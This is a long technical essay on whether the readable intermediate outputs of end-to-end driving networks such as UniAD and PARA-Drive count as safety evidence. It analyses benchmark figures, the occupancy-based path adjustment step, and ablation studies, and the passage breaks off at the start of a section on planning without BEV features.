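# Intermediate outputs of end-to-end driving models as safety evidence

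## What intermediate outputs are and why they might count as safety evidence

An automated driving system takes readings from cameras, and often from lidar and radar, and produces a path for the vehicle to follow several times a second. Engineers long built these systems as a chain of separate programs. Many now build end-to-end models instead, which are neural networks whose parts are trained together to turn sensor data into planned motion. Some of these networks also produce results that people can read, called intermediate outputs, such as boxes around other road users, a map of the lanes, or an occupancy grid, which gives the probability that something occupies, or soon will occupy, each patch of ground. UniAD, a research model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the best-known example.

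People who assess the safety of such a vehicle would like to treat these outputs as evidence. A display that shows a box around a pedestrian and a planned path bending around the box looks like a record of how the network reached its plan. It may be one, but the network may also have produced the box and the path in parallel, without using the box to plan the path.

### The modular stack and its interfaces

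The older design is the modular stack. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual parts: perception detects road users and locates the vehicle, planning turns that description into a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Many stacks add a prediction module, which forecasts where other road users will go. The modules pass each other compact, readable data, mostly boxes, lanes and forecast paths.

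Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h past a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van 25 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², takes roughly 14 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect. In a modular stack, an engineer can divide those 0.8 seconds among the modules and write a requirement for each. For example, perception must output a box labelled "pedestrian", close enough to the true position, within a set number of milliseconds.

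A tester can then check each side of the interface separately. To test perception, the tester feeds it recorded images and compares the boxes it produces with human labels. To test the planner, the tester feeds it made-up boxes, without a camera, and checks whether it brakes. Together, the two results support an argument about the whole car because the box is the only information the planner receives about the pedestrian.

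Intermediate outputs also help engineers trace errors after a failure. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) says modular designs make the origin of an error easy to find. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company once preferred explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Tesla left them because writing human values into code proved too hard.

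The same bottleneck loses information. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) points to thresholds and filters between modules. If perception gives the half-hidden pedestrian a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the planner receives a scene without the pedestrian. Early errors also accumulate, since each module uses the previous one's result as if it were correct.

### What joint training changes

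"End-to-end" once meant a network that went straight from camera pixels to steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term overloaded. It points out that many current systems have considerable internal structure and count as end-to-end because training couples their parts around the final driving behaviour. According to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), these hybrids, such as UniAD and PARA-Drive, grew out of concerns about the interpretability and safety of direct pixel-to-steering networks.

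The early layers of the network turn images into latent features, which are vectors of numbers that encode information about the scene but that people can't read directly. Many driving models arrange these features as a grid seen from above, with the vehicle in the middle, called bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. A query is a latent vector that represents one thing, such as a pedestrian or a lane line, and gathers information about it from the BEV features. A head is the part of the network that produces one named result, such as boxes from a detection head or lanes from a mapping head. The planner, which produces the vehicle's own path, is also a head.

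Engineers train the heads on human labels, and this extra training on tasks other than driving is auxiliary supervision. In outline, the training process minimises a weighted sum:

total error = planning error + Σₖ λₖ × (error on task k)

Here each λₖ is a weight that the engineers choose. Every term updates the shared features during training, so detection labels improve the features that the planner uses, and the planning error changes the features that the detection head uses. But the sum as written has no term that penalizes disagreement between the plan and the boxes, so the network can improve at both tasks by using different features for each.

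Joint training also changes the interfaces between modules. In a modular stack, engineers specify them. Mathias Pillin of the supplier Bosch said that in his company's jointly trained design, "the interfaces between the modules are being adapted along the way". He meant this as an advantage, and it may well be one for driving performance. *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, by Junko Yoshida, reports that someone in the audience asked how interpretable the adapted interface was and got no clear answer.

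### How researchers score a plan

An open-loop test compares the model's plan with what a human driver did in a recording, usually from nuScenes, a public dataset of short clips from real streets. Researchers report L2 distance and collision rate. L2 distance is the straight-line gap, in metres, between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment, normally over three seconds in half-second steps. Collision rate is the percentage of cases in which the planned position overlaps another road user.

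In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next. CARLA, an open-source simulator, was the most popular choice in the survey by Liao and colleagues. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where other traffic moves but doesn't react to the car.

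Open-loop scores dominate the literature on intermediate outputs, and they deserve suspicion. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, which introduced UniAD, reported an average L2 distance of 1.03 metres and a collision rate of 0.31%, and described the results as "verifying the safety of our system". Weng and colleagues later found that the evaluation had left out pedestrians, so hitting one could not count as a collision. After they removed the false collisions caused by a coarse grid and a badly oriented vehicle outline, UniAD's rate was 0.08%. Including pedestrians raised it to 0.40%.

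AD-MLP, a small network with no perception, plans from the vehicle's own past positions and its ego status (speed, acceleration and turning rate). It beat UniAD on average L2 distance, 0.56 metres to 0.83, and on collision rate, 0.20% to 0.40%, because most of the recorded driving goes straight ahead. On 686 harder frames, with turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, against 0.15% for UniAD. A planner can therefore get a good overall open-loop score without responding to anything outside the vehicle.

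### The claim that only black-box testing remains

Black-box testing judges a system by its behaviour alone. White-box methods use full access to the internals, and grey-box testing uses partial access. Stanford HAI's *How AI Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* describes a form of white-box testing that tries to prove that failure cannot occur, but this takes far too much computation for a whole driving system.

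Critics of end-to-end driving often seem to hold that it leaves the assessor with only black-box testing. The best-known critics do not say this quite so bluntly, but several different objections point to that conclusion.

One concern about end-to-end driving models is that nobody can read the network. Karl Iagnemma, founder of the automated-taxi startup nuTonomy, raised it early on in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, calling the output of an end-to-end system "a fairly inscrutable function". Phil Koopman, professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the same point for years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman imagined engineers training a car around people in orange safety shirts. The network might have learned to recognise the shirts rather than the people, and a test with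 the same shirts would not reveal which. "Testing alone does not create safe software", Koopman (2024) wrote in lecture slides. In the interview with Yoshida, Koopman proposed a layer in the middle of the system that people could "wiretap". Intermediate outputs are an obvious candidate for that layer.

Missy Cummings, a professor of AI and robotics at George Mason University, worries more about unfamiliar situations, in which an end-to-end system could fail badly. She wants companies to "point to test results" for whatever they say a car can do. That is a reasonable demand of any architecture, whether or not its internals are readable.

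The fullest case comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems that sells a competing architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, named three requirements that they doubted a single network could meet. The first is that engineers should be able to fix a reproducible mistake at once without making the system worse elsewhere. The second is that failures should be extremely rare. Here they cited a Tesla demonstration that went about an hour between failures, but that 2023 figure is weak evidence about current systems. The third requirement, transparency, remains more relevant. A car that passes a row of parked vehicles slowly is safer if a child runs out, but it is also less useful, and they argue that society, through its regulators, should have a say in that trade-off. If a network has learned its speed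 from examples, there is no setting for regulators to inspect.

Practice is less clear-cut than the slogan suggests. Of the 100 testers whom Liao and colleagues surveyed, 20 worked on end-to-end systems. Among those 20, 65% used black-box testing, 50% used grey-box testing, which can include checks on the network's intermediate layers, and none used white-box testing. The sample is tiny and mostly academic. Black-box testing was also the norm for modular stacks, used by 90% of those who tested whole systems and 60% of those who tested single modules. The advantage of a modular stack is that testers can also test each module as a black box and then combine the results. Stated carefully, the claim is that joint training takes this option away.

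Losing it would matter because whole-system tests generalise poorly. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out that most test methods assume a car that passes a hard case will also pass an easier one, so a car that stops for a pedestrian who appears at 20 metres should also stop for one at 25. They tested eight openly available autopilots, and most lacked either this kind of consistency or a related one, that a car which completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. If a car lacks the first kind, stopping in a test at one distance does not show that it would stop at another.

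### The case that modular end-to-end designs stay interpretable

Hu and colleagues share some of the critics' concerns. They call a network that predicts the path with no supervision of perception "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability", and propose UniAD's chain of supervised tasks as the better approach. Weng and colleagues write that such designs keep safety and interpretability while still optimising every part for planning. Some safety analysts already use this structure. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis framework, models perception, prediction and planning inside an end-to-end network as separate units and checks for unsafe actions within and between them.

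The two research papers also contain reasons for caution. PARA-Drive's planner can still work when engineers switch off the mapping, motion and occupancy heads while the car drives. Hu and colleagues mention a case in which UniAD planned a reasonable path although the tracker had missed objects entirely. They count this as a strength, but for an assessor it means that the plan can draw on something other than the tracker's boxes, so a correct box is weaker evidence about the plan. In these papers, "interpretability" mostly means that readable outputs exist, whereas safety evidence also requires that those outputs be connected to the path the car takes.

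### Four roles an output can play

An intermediate output can serve as a training aid, a diagnostic display, a planner input or a constraint on the plan. The same output may fill more than one of these roles.

Suppose the engineers used the detection head only as a training aid and removed it before release. Training with its labels pushed the shared features to carry information about pedestrians, and its score on new images shows how well those features locate a person at 25 metres. This is useful to know about the features in general, but on the street with the van the released model produces no box to check, so the assessor can conclude only that the network had the means to register the pedestrian.

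If the detection head keeps running and its boxes go to a screen or a log, the head serves as a diagnostic display. Suppose a box appears around the pedestrian after 0.2 seconds and the car brakes. The car may have braked because of the pedestrian or because of a learned tendency to slow down beside parked vans, and the log would look the same in both cases. A missing box is more informative because it suggests that the features are poor in this scene, and engineers can search the logs for such weak spots. Even then, the planner may have extracted information from those features that the detection head missed.

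If the planner takes the box as an input, the box could have caused the braking, and the assessor can test this by deleting the box, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the car still brakes. Often, though, the planner gets the pedestrian's query instead of the box. The box on the screen and the plan then both come from the query, and neither comes from the other. The query may also contain information that the box leaves out, such as which way the pedestrian is facing.

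A constraint is stronger. Let Oₜ(c) be the predicted probability that something occupies ground cell c at time t, and let Fₜ be the cells that the car would cover at time t if it followed the plan. A hard constraint rejects any plan for which Oₜ(c) exceeds a fixed limit for some cell c in Fₜ at some time t. The safety argument then divides into two questions, much as it did in the modular stack: how often the grid misses a pedestrian at a given distance or shows one too late, and whether the check works. If the grid only adds a penalty to a score, these questions are harder to separate, because progress or comfort can outweigh the penalty.

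Even a hard constraint applies only to what the output represents. Before the pedestrian steps out, the van hides the ground behind it, and the constraint has no effect there unless the grid assigns some probability to a person being there. Something else in the network determines whether the car has already slowed down, which is the trade-off that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want regulators to see.

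### The assessor's questions in order

The first question is whether an intermediate output is accurate, because an inaccurate one is poor evidence in any role. Ordinary perception benchmarks measure this, and scores can be low. Hu and colleagues report that UniAD's tracker recovered 47% of the labelled objects in its nuScenes test. Many of the missed objects were probably distant or off the car's path, but an assessor would want the figure for pedestrians within braking distance.

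The next question is whether the output reaches the planner, which a reader can determine from the architecture and the code. If no connection exists, the output is at most a training aid or a display.

An intermediate output can be connected to the planner and still have little effect on the plan, so the assessor must also check whether the plan depends on it. Researchers test this by retraining the model without one of its tasks or connections, or by altering an output in a trained model and checking whether the planned path changes.

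The last question is whether any information bypasses the intermediate output. If the planner also takes the BEV features directly as input, the car may brake for a pedestrian who has no bounding box, or keep driving towards a pedestrian who has one, and testing the boxes alone will not reveal this.

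## Tracing which outputs reach the planner in UniAD

An analyst can find out which outputs reach a planner by working backwards from it. This means listing everything the planner takes in while the car is driving, finding the part of the network that produces each item, and repeating the process for each part until reaching the sensors. The analyst then labels each link with what it carries and when it exists. A link can carry decoded outputs such as box coordinates, latent features, or both, and some links exist only during training or only when the finished model runs. Weng and colleagues drew UniAD and three other models this way, with separate markings for latent features, decoded outputs and links that exist only at test time.

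UniAD is a good model to practise on because its developers published the code and a long technical supplement. The modules TrackFormer, MapFormer, MotionFormer and OccFormer come before the planner, and each produces an output that people can inspect.

### From the cameras to the planner

UniAD first turns the camera images into a BEV grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell is about half a metre wide and holds 256 numbers. The released version also feeds ego status into this grid, as Li, Yu and colleagues note in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* The later modules draw on the grid through attention, which compares a query with the available features and updates the query with their weighted average, giving the best matches the most weight.

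TrackFormer starts with 900 queries for possible road users, and a decoder turns each query into a box and a confidence score. UniAD then filters the queries by score. According to Hu and colleagues, a new query needs a score of 0.4 to pass, and UniAD drops a tracked one once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. So this end-to-end model still has the kind of confidence threshold that can lose a half-hidden pedestrian in a modular stack. The boxes go to the display, while the remaining queries go on to the next modules, along with each road user's decoded position. TrackFormer also handles an ego query, which represents the vehicle itself.

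MapFormer has 300 queries for lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings, plus one for the drivable area. Extra layers turn these queries into the coloured map on the display. MotionFormer takes the 300 queries from before those layers, so it receives neither the drawn map nor the drivable-area query. The missing query matters later, when the car's path has to stay on the road.

MotionFormer forecasts six possible paths, each six seconds long, for every tracked road user. It takes in the latent queries from TrackFormer and MapFormer and samples the BEV grid near each forecast endpoint. It also uses each road user's decoded position and heading to position and rotate a set of typical movements extracted from the training data, which serve as starting guesses for the path. If TrackFormer gets a car's heading wrong, the starting guesses for that car point the wrong way. The ego query passes through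 MotionFormer with the other queries and picks up information about the other road users and the map.

OccFormer combines the BEV grid with the features and positions of the tracked road users, and predicts which cells they will occupy now and over the next two seconds. It produces one layer per tracked road user and then merges the layers. A road user that TrackFormer misses gets no layer, so it can't appear in the merged occupancy map.

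The planner takes in two versions of the ego query, one from TrackFormer and one from MotionFormer, and a command to turn left, turn right or keep straight. It merges these into a single plan query, which gathers information from the BEV grid through three layers of attention. A small network then converts the result into six waypoints covering three seconds. The planner does not receive the boxes, the drawn map or the forecast paths of other road users.

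In UniAD, information about a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can reach the planner through the pedestrian's track query, which influences the ego query in MotionFormer, or directly through the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. The bounding box drawn on the screen is not part of either route, so switching off the code that draws it would not change the planned path. However, the decoded position that the box shows does have some influence through MotionFormer.

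Hu and colleagues tested how much the direct route contributes by removing the planner's attention to the BEV grid. At one second, 0.56% of plans collided without this attention, compared with 0.35% with it. At three seconds the gap was small, 1.64% against 1.58%, and the plan made without the grid was closer to the human driver's path. In this open-loop test, the planner could achieve most of its score with the ego query alone.

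Two further links exist only in training. One is a penalty on plans that overlap other road users' boxes, with extra safety margins of up to a metre. It encourages the network to produce plans that agree with the boxes. The other is the planning error, which adjusts less of the network than "end-to-end" suggests. Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping first, then froze the BEV encoder before training all the tasks together. The planning error therefore changes the queries and the heads but not the BEV grid, whose contents are learned only from detection, tracking and mapping.

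### The occupancy step

One decoded output, OccFormer's occupancy prediction, does reach the plan. When the finished model runs, UniAD shifts the six waypoints away from the cells that OccFormer predicts will be occupied. It does this with Newton's method, a numerical technique that uses the slope and curvature of a function to find its minimum. Training doesn't include this step.

Let τ̂ be the path from the network, τ an adjusted path, and τₜ its waypoint at time t. The step looks for the path with the lowest cost:

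cost(τ) = λ₁ × ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ × Σₜ D(τₜ)

D(τₜ) = Σ over occupied cells c near τₜ of [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−‖τₜ − c‖² / 2σ²)

The first term pulls the path back towards the network's plan. The second adds a bell-shaped penalty around every occupied cell within a distance d of the waypoint, which pushes the waypoint away from those cells. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 5, σ = 1 and d = 5.

Suppose one waypoint lies one metre to the side of one occupied cell. Multiplied by λ₂, the hill is about 1.99 high at its centre and 1.21 at one metre, so if the waypoint stays put, the total to be minimised is 1.21. Moving it another half-metre away gives 0.50 for the shift plus 0.65 for the hill, a total of 1.15. Moving it a full metre gives 1.27. The total is lowest for a shift of just under half a metre.

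When the waypoint is aimed straight at the cell, the objective is 1.99 if it stays there, 2.21 if it moves one metre and 2.27 if it moves two, so staying on the obstacle gives the lowest value. A parked car fills about thirty cells, and their combined penalties push the waypoint away much more strongly. Still, the example shows that the step applies a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so it can accept a path through a cell that the model itself marks as occupied.

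An assessor tracing the links can find other limits in the map passed to this step. It leaves out every road user that TrackFormer missed. It covers only the first two seconds of the three-second plan, so the assessor should check in the code what the step uses for the last second. UniAD's evaluation excluded pedestrians, and if OccFormer's training labels leave them out too, the step can't move the path away from them. The step's cost function also has no term that keeps the car on the road.

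### Why measurements of the step disagree

Hu and colleagues found that the step reduced the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. Averaging their figures for one, two and three seconds gives about 0.73% without the step and 0.53% with it. The plans also moved slightly further from the human driver's path.

Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the step increased collisions. They retrained UniAD after fixing a bug in its code and scored it with their own stricter protocol. Its average collision rate was 0.40% with the step and 0.16% without it. At one second, removing the step cut the rate from 0.32% to zero. They attribute this to the network not being trained with the step, and show that the step often produces zigzag paths when several objects are close.

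Using the officially released weights, Li and colleagues found that the step lowered collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised collisions with the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. They attribute the increase to the missing map term, without which a path can move away from a car and onto the pavement with no extra penalty.

These tests are all open-loop. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested the step in closed loop in *NeuroNCAP*. They rebuilt 14 nuScenes scenes in a simulator that renders realistic camera images, and inserted a vehicle that the car would hit after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs without the step and 68.7% with it. Most of the benefit came from stationary obstacles, where the crash rate fell from 87.8% to 34.8%. The rate fell only from 98.4% to 92.4% for oncoming vehicles, and hardly changed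 for vehicles crossing from the side.

| Test | Model | What counts as a collision | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Short training run for ablations | Overlap with vehicles, at 3 s | 1.39% | 1.05% |
| Weng and colleagues | Retrained after a bug fix | Overlap with vehicles or pedestrians, average over 3 s | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| Li and colleagues | Released weights | Overlap with other road users, average | 0.62% | 0.51% |
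| Li and colleagues | Released weights | Overlap with the road edge, average | 1.72% | 7.83% |
| Ljungbergh and colleagues | Released weights | Crash in a staged closed-loop scenario | 88.6% | 68.7% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each test counts. The step moves waypoints off cells that the model predicts vehicles will occupy, and the original test counted overlaps with vehicles on a similar half-metre grid, so the step reduced almost exactly what the test measured. A test that adds pedestrians or road edges also counts hazards that a car may meet when it swerves. The original test was also noisy. Weng and colleagues found that it recorded collisions in 0.38% of cases even for the human drivers' own paths, which is more than the step's reported benefit.

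The collision rate also depends on how results are averaged. The same predictions from VAD, another end-to-end model with readable outputs, gave a collision rate of 0.21% when each score also averaged in the earlier moments of the plan, and 0.51% when it didn't.

The starting plan may matter most. Let p be the share of plans that collide without the step, r the share of those that the step rescues, and s the share of safe plans that it spoils. Then:

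change in collision rate = s × (1 − p) − r × p

In Weng and colleagues' test, p was 0.16%. Even if the step had fixed every colliding plan, it would have raised the collision rate by making more than about one in 620 safe plans collide. In the closed-loop test p was 88.6%, so there were few safe runs to make worse and many bad ones to fix. The collision figures for other road users fit this pattern. The step helped most where the raw plan was worst, helped a little in the middle, and did harm where the raw plan was already good. This is an inference from four tests that differ in other ways, and none of the open-loop papers tested the step under another paper's protocol.

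The open-loop differences are also small in absolute terms. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, each with about 40 labelled frames, for a total of roughly 6,000. The gap of 0.11 percentage points in Li and colleagues' result is about seven frames, and several of them may come from the same few seconds of driving. The increase in road-edge collisions is about 370 frames. Cars can legitimately cross some of the marked road edges, but the step's effect on these collisions is too large to dismiss as noise.

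An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the step as a general safety layer. Ljungbergh and colleagues saw the car steer around some obstacles but clip others, because the step doesn't account enough for the car's width. In some runs the step made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact. This can happen because the step moves each waypoint separately. If the planned path runs through a stopped car, the step may push the waypoints before its centre backwards and those beyond it forwards. The car then has to cover a longer gap in the same time, so it accelerates.

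Later tests found similar overall crash rates. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reran the closed-loop scenarios with the step on and got a crash rate of 63.9%. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 66.7%, and its 33.1% rate for stationary obstacles suggests that the step was on there too. Fine-tuning UniAD on generated dangerous scenarios lowered the overall rate only to 65.2%.

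### What the task ablation says about the planner

The other evidence that UniAD's intermediate tasks help the plan comes from retraining it without some of them. Hu and colleagues reported these average collision rates:

| Tasks trained | Collision rate | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | 0.773% | 1.131 m |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning | 0.717% | 1.014 m |
| All tasks, including occupancy | 0.430% | 1.004 m |
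| All tasks, but with separate heads | 0.941% | 1.154 m |

Almost all of the reduction in collisions came when the occupancy task was added. Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting brought the plan closer to the human path, but it lowered the collision rate by only 0.056 percentage points, which is three or four frames. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* concludes that a safe plan needs both motion forecasting and occupancy prediction, but these results support a narrower claim. When the tasks had separate heads, sharing features but not feeding each other, the collision rate was higher than with planning alone, so labels for other tasks didn't help by themselves in this experiment.

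The fall from 0.717% to 0.430% might have happened because occupancy training improved the network's plan, or because the occupancy step corrected the plan afterwards. The step needs an occupancy head, so only the models with that head could have benefited from it. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the step was on.

In the paper's separate test of the planner, a model with the occupancy head but without the step had an average collision rate of about 0.73%, close to the 0.717% of the model with no occupancy head. Adding the step lowered the rate by about 0.20 points. If the same holds here, the step accounts for roughly 70% of the 0.287-point gain, and occupancy as a training task accounts for much less. The L2 distances fit this explanation less well, because the step increased L2 distance in the planner test, but the model with all tasks has the lowest L2 distance in the table. The runs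 evidently differ in other ways. The gain probably includes the effect of the step, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

Running the same trained model with the step on and off would easily check this. Until someone does, the 0.430% is weak evidence that predicting occupancy teaches the network to plan more safely. Hu and colleagues also trained these models for 8 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of the usual 20, and reported a single figure for each without any spread. UniAD's training normally starts from weights that another team had already trained to detect objects. If the planning-only model started from them too, it also benefited from detection labels, even though it leaves out the detection task.

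### How accurate the heads are

TrackFormer found 47% of labelled objects (a recall of 0.467). Its overall tracking score, which penalises false detections and mixed-up identities, was 0.359 out of a possible 1. A separate tracker that Hu and colleagues built for comparison scored 0.378, slightly higher than the joint model.

"Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving" reports map accuracy as overlap, the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area that either covers. Overlap was 69.1% for the drivable area, 31.3% for lanes, 25.7% for dividers and only 13.8% for pedestrian crossings. MotionFormer doesn't receive the query for the drivable area, the most accurate of the four. Pedestrians are to be expected at crossings, but an assessor could not rely on the displayed map to show where the crossings are.

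The motion forecasts look much better, with an average error of 0.71 metres, but the measure is generous. It counts only the best of the six forecast paths for each vehicle and leaves out every vehicle that TrackFormer missed or placed more than a metre from its true position. The occupancy overlap was 63.4% near the car and 40.2% over a wider area. These scores matter more than the others because the occupancy step uses this map directly. For a later version, OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)* lists almost the same occupancy overlap, 64.0%, a slightly larger forecast error of 0.79 metres and an average collision rate of 0.29%.

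Average recall also doesn't show how well the model detects the objects that matter most. In the closed-loop scenarios, Ljungbergh and colleagues measured recall for the vehicle the car was about to hit. At 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected it in 83% to 98% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. They counted any overlap, or a centre within two metres, as a detection. The simulator can't render pedestrians properly, so there is still no figure for the person behind the van.

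### When the boxes and the plan disagree

UniAD usually detected the vehicle but, without the occupancy step, usually drove into it. Ljungbergh and colleagues built a crude alternative planner that used UniAD's own detections and braked if anything was in a corridor less than two seconds ahead. It crashed into stationary obstacles in 9.6% of runs, while UniAD's raw plan crashed in 87.8%. The detections therefore contained the information needed to stop, but UniAD's planner did not act on it.

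Ordinary driving data support the same conclusion. Xiong and colleagues examined the plans of UniAD and three similar models on nuScenes, and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. Only 11% to 21% of those collisions involved a road user the model had failed to detect. In the rest, the model had detected the road user but still planned a path too close to it.

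UniAD's planner can also attend to objects that its tracker, TrackFormer, has missed. Hu and colleagues show a scene near an intersection in which TrackFormer misses a fast-approaching car in one frame and a stationary car in two. The planner still attends strongly to both cars, and the planned path looks reasonable. In their slides, Hu and colleagues label such objects "Undetected by TrackFormer" and "Still Attended by Planner", and they present this as robustness.

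The BEV grid can still give the planner information about a car that falls below the detection threshold, which is an advantage for driving. But this second source of information weakens the claim that the detections are an interface like the one in a modular stack, because testing how the planner responds to boxes doesn't cover everything it responds to.

The example is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because it is one hand-picked scene and strong attention to a region doesn't prove that the region changed the plan. The advantage doesn't extend to the occupancy step either. The occupancy map is the only readable output that acts directly on UniAD's plan, but OccFormer builds it only from tracked road users. The map therefore fails in the same cases as the tracker, and the occupancy step can't move the path away from either missed car.

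## Retraining without a task or a connection

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model, retrain it and compare the results. Hu and colleagues did this to UniAD by removing some of its tasks. Ablations are the usual evidence that intermediate tasks improve a driving plan. Because retraining changes the whole network, including the parts the researchers left in place, ablations rarely show that the finished planner uses the readable outputs, though readers often take them as evidence of this.

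### What an ablation can show

Researchers can retrain a model without a task or a connection. They remove the occupancy task by dropping its labels and its head, so the network is not trained to predict occupancy. They remove the connection from occupancy to the planner by keeping the labels and the head but not passing the head's output to the planner.

Let θ be the weights of a network trained with task k, θ₋ₖ the weights of one trained without it, and S a driving score. Removing the task measures this:

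effect of training on task k = S(θ) − S(θ₋ₖ)

The formula compares two different networks. An assessor usually has one network and wants to know whether its plan depends on output k in a given scene:

dependence on output k = plan(θ, output k) − plan(θ, altered output k)

Training a network to produce an intermediate output can change the planner's behavior substantially even when the planner doesn't use that output at all. Suppose a detection head and a planner both read the BEV features. Training on pedestrian labels improves those features, so the planner brakes earlier for the person behind the van than it would in a network retrained without the labels. Deleting the pedestrian's box from the first network doesn't affect the braking, because the box only goes to the screen.

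Link ablations can also understate how much a planner relies on a link. Suppose the planner brakes because of the pedestrian's query, and researchers cut the route from that query and retrain. The new planner may learn to brake using the BEV features instead, leaving the score unchanged. That score shows that a planner can do without the link, but not whether the original planner relied on it.

Removing or adding a task can also change how well training goes. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) trained all of UniAD's tasks together from the start, instead of training tracking and mapping first. Performance fell on every task they measured, and the average planning error rose from 1.03 to 2.01 metres. The tasks and connections were the same in both cases, so the training schedule alone can cause a difference this large.

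### Removing links from UniAD

Weng and colleagues ran the most systematic ablation of this kind while designing PARA-Drive. They started from UniAD because it had the widest range of tasks, and built a framework for switching tasks and links on or off. They treated the network as a graph in which the mapping, motion forecasting (which includes tracking), occupancy and planning modules all read the BEV features. In UniAD, four links also connect these modules: mapping to motion, motion to occupancy, motion to planning, and occupancy to planning (the occupancy step).

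Removing links did not hurt the plan overall, and removing two of them helped:

| Links between modules | Collision rate | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| All four (UniAD) | 0.40% | 0.83 m |
| Without mapping to motion | 0.30% | 0.75 m |
| Without the occupancy step | 0.16% | 0.74 m |
| Without either of these (the "improved baseline") | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Improved baseline, also without motion to occupancy | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
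| Improved baseline, also without motion to planning | 0.20% | 0.57 m |

Weng and colleagues attribute the harm from the mapping link to noise in UniAD's early-stage map queries. When they used filtered queries from the final stage, the model had a 0.19% collision rate and an error of 0.68 metres, still slightly worse than with no link.

They also added links that UniAD lacks. Sending occupancy queries straight to the planner gave the lowest collision rate in the comparison, 0.09%, but increased the L2 distance from 0.53 to 0.63 metres. They describe this as a decrease in performance. Someone judging safety might prefer the model that collides less, even though it resembles the human driver less, but there is too little evidence to decide. The fall from 0.13% to 0.09% amounts to two or three frames in a test of about 6,000, and they report no repeat training runs.

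They attribute the small differences to redundancy, since the planner already reads the BEV features, which contain much of the information the queries would provide. This explanation fits the results, but it also limits what we can infer from them about UniAD. A retrained planner can use the BEV features to replace information from the motion link, whether or not UniAD's own planner relied on that link.

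### Removing the tasks

For the task ablation, Weng and colleagues used a version whose planner takes only the BEV features as input, with no queries or outputs from the other modules. They dropped one task at a time and counted collisions, off-road errors (where the plan leaves the road) and off-lane errors (where a planned waypoint falls in a different lane from the human driver's).

| Tasks trained besides planning | Collision rate | L2 distance | Off-road | Off-lane |
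|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, occupancy and motion | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Without mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Without occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Without motion | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

The collision rate roughly triples without occupancy or motion, although the planner never receives the output of either task. The benefit must therefore come through training, which shapes the BEV features that the planner uses. Off-road errors also rise thirteenfold without occupancy labels, even though these labels describe where road users are, not where the road ends. This looks like a general loss of quality in the features or the training rather than the loss of one specific piece of information.

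Dropping the mapping task slightly improved both the collision rate and the L2 distance, and the damage appeared only in the lane and road errors. A table without those errors would make the mapping task look useless.

The effect of a task also depends on the links. A model trained without occupancy, but with motion queries sent to the planner, had a collision rate of 0.14% and an off-lane rate of 0.82%, both better than with all three tasks and no link. Dropping motion and linking occupancy to the planner gave 0.25% and 1.33%. Whether occupancy was necessary for safe planning therefore depended on the wiring. Evidence about a task in one architecture doesn't apply to another without a new test.

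PARA-Drive, the design that came out of this work, trains all the tasks in parallel and gives the planner only the BEV features, a command and, optionally, ego status and past positions. Without ego status, its collision rate was 0.17% and its L2 distance was 0.56 metres. Its readable outputs are about as accurate as UniAD's, with similar detection and mapping scores.

Engineers can turn those outputs off while the car drives, which makes PARA-Drive about 2.8 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues suggest running the extra heads at a lower rate, or only when someone needs a display or a safety check. Because the planner takes no input from those heads, its plan is the same whether they are on or off. In PARA-Drive the boxes are a training aid and a diagnostic display, unless engineers add a separate check that compares them with the plan.

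### Planning without the BEV features

In another test, more relevant to an assessor, Weng and colleagues stopped the planner from reading the BEV features and gave it information from one module at a time, either as human-readable decoded output or as latent queries. The planner also received the driving command.

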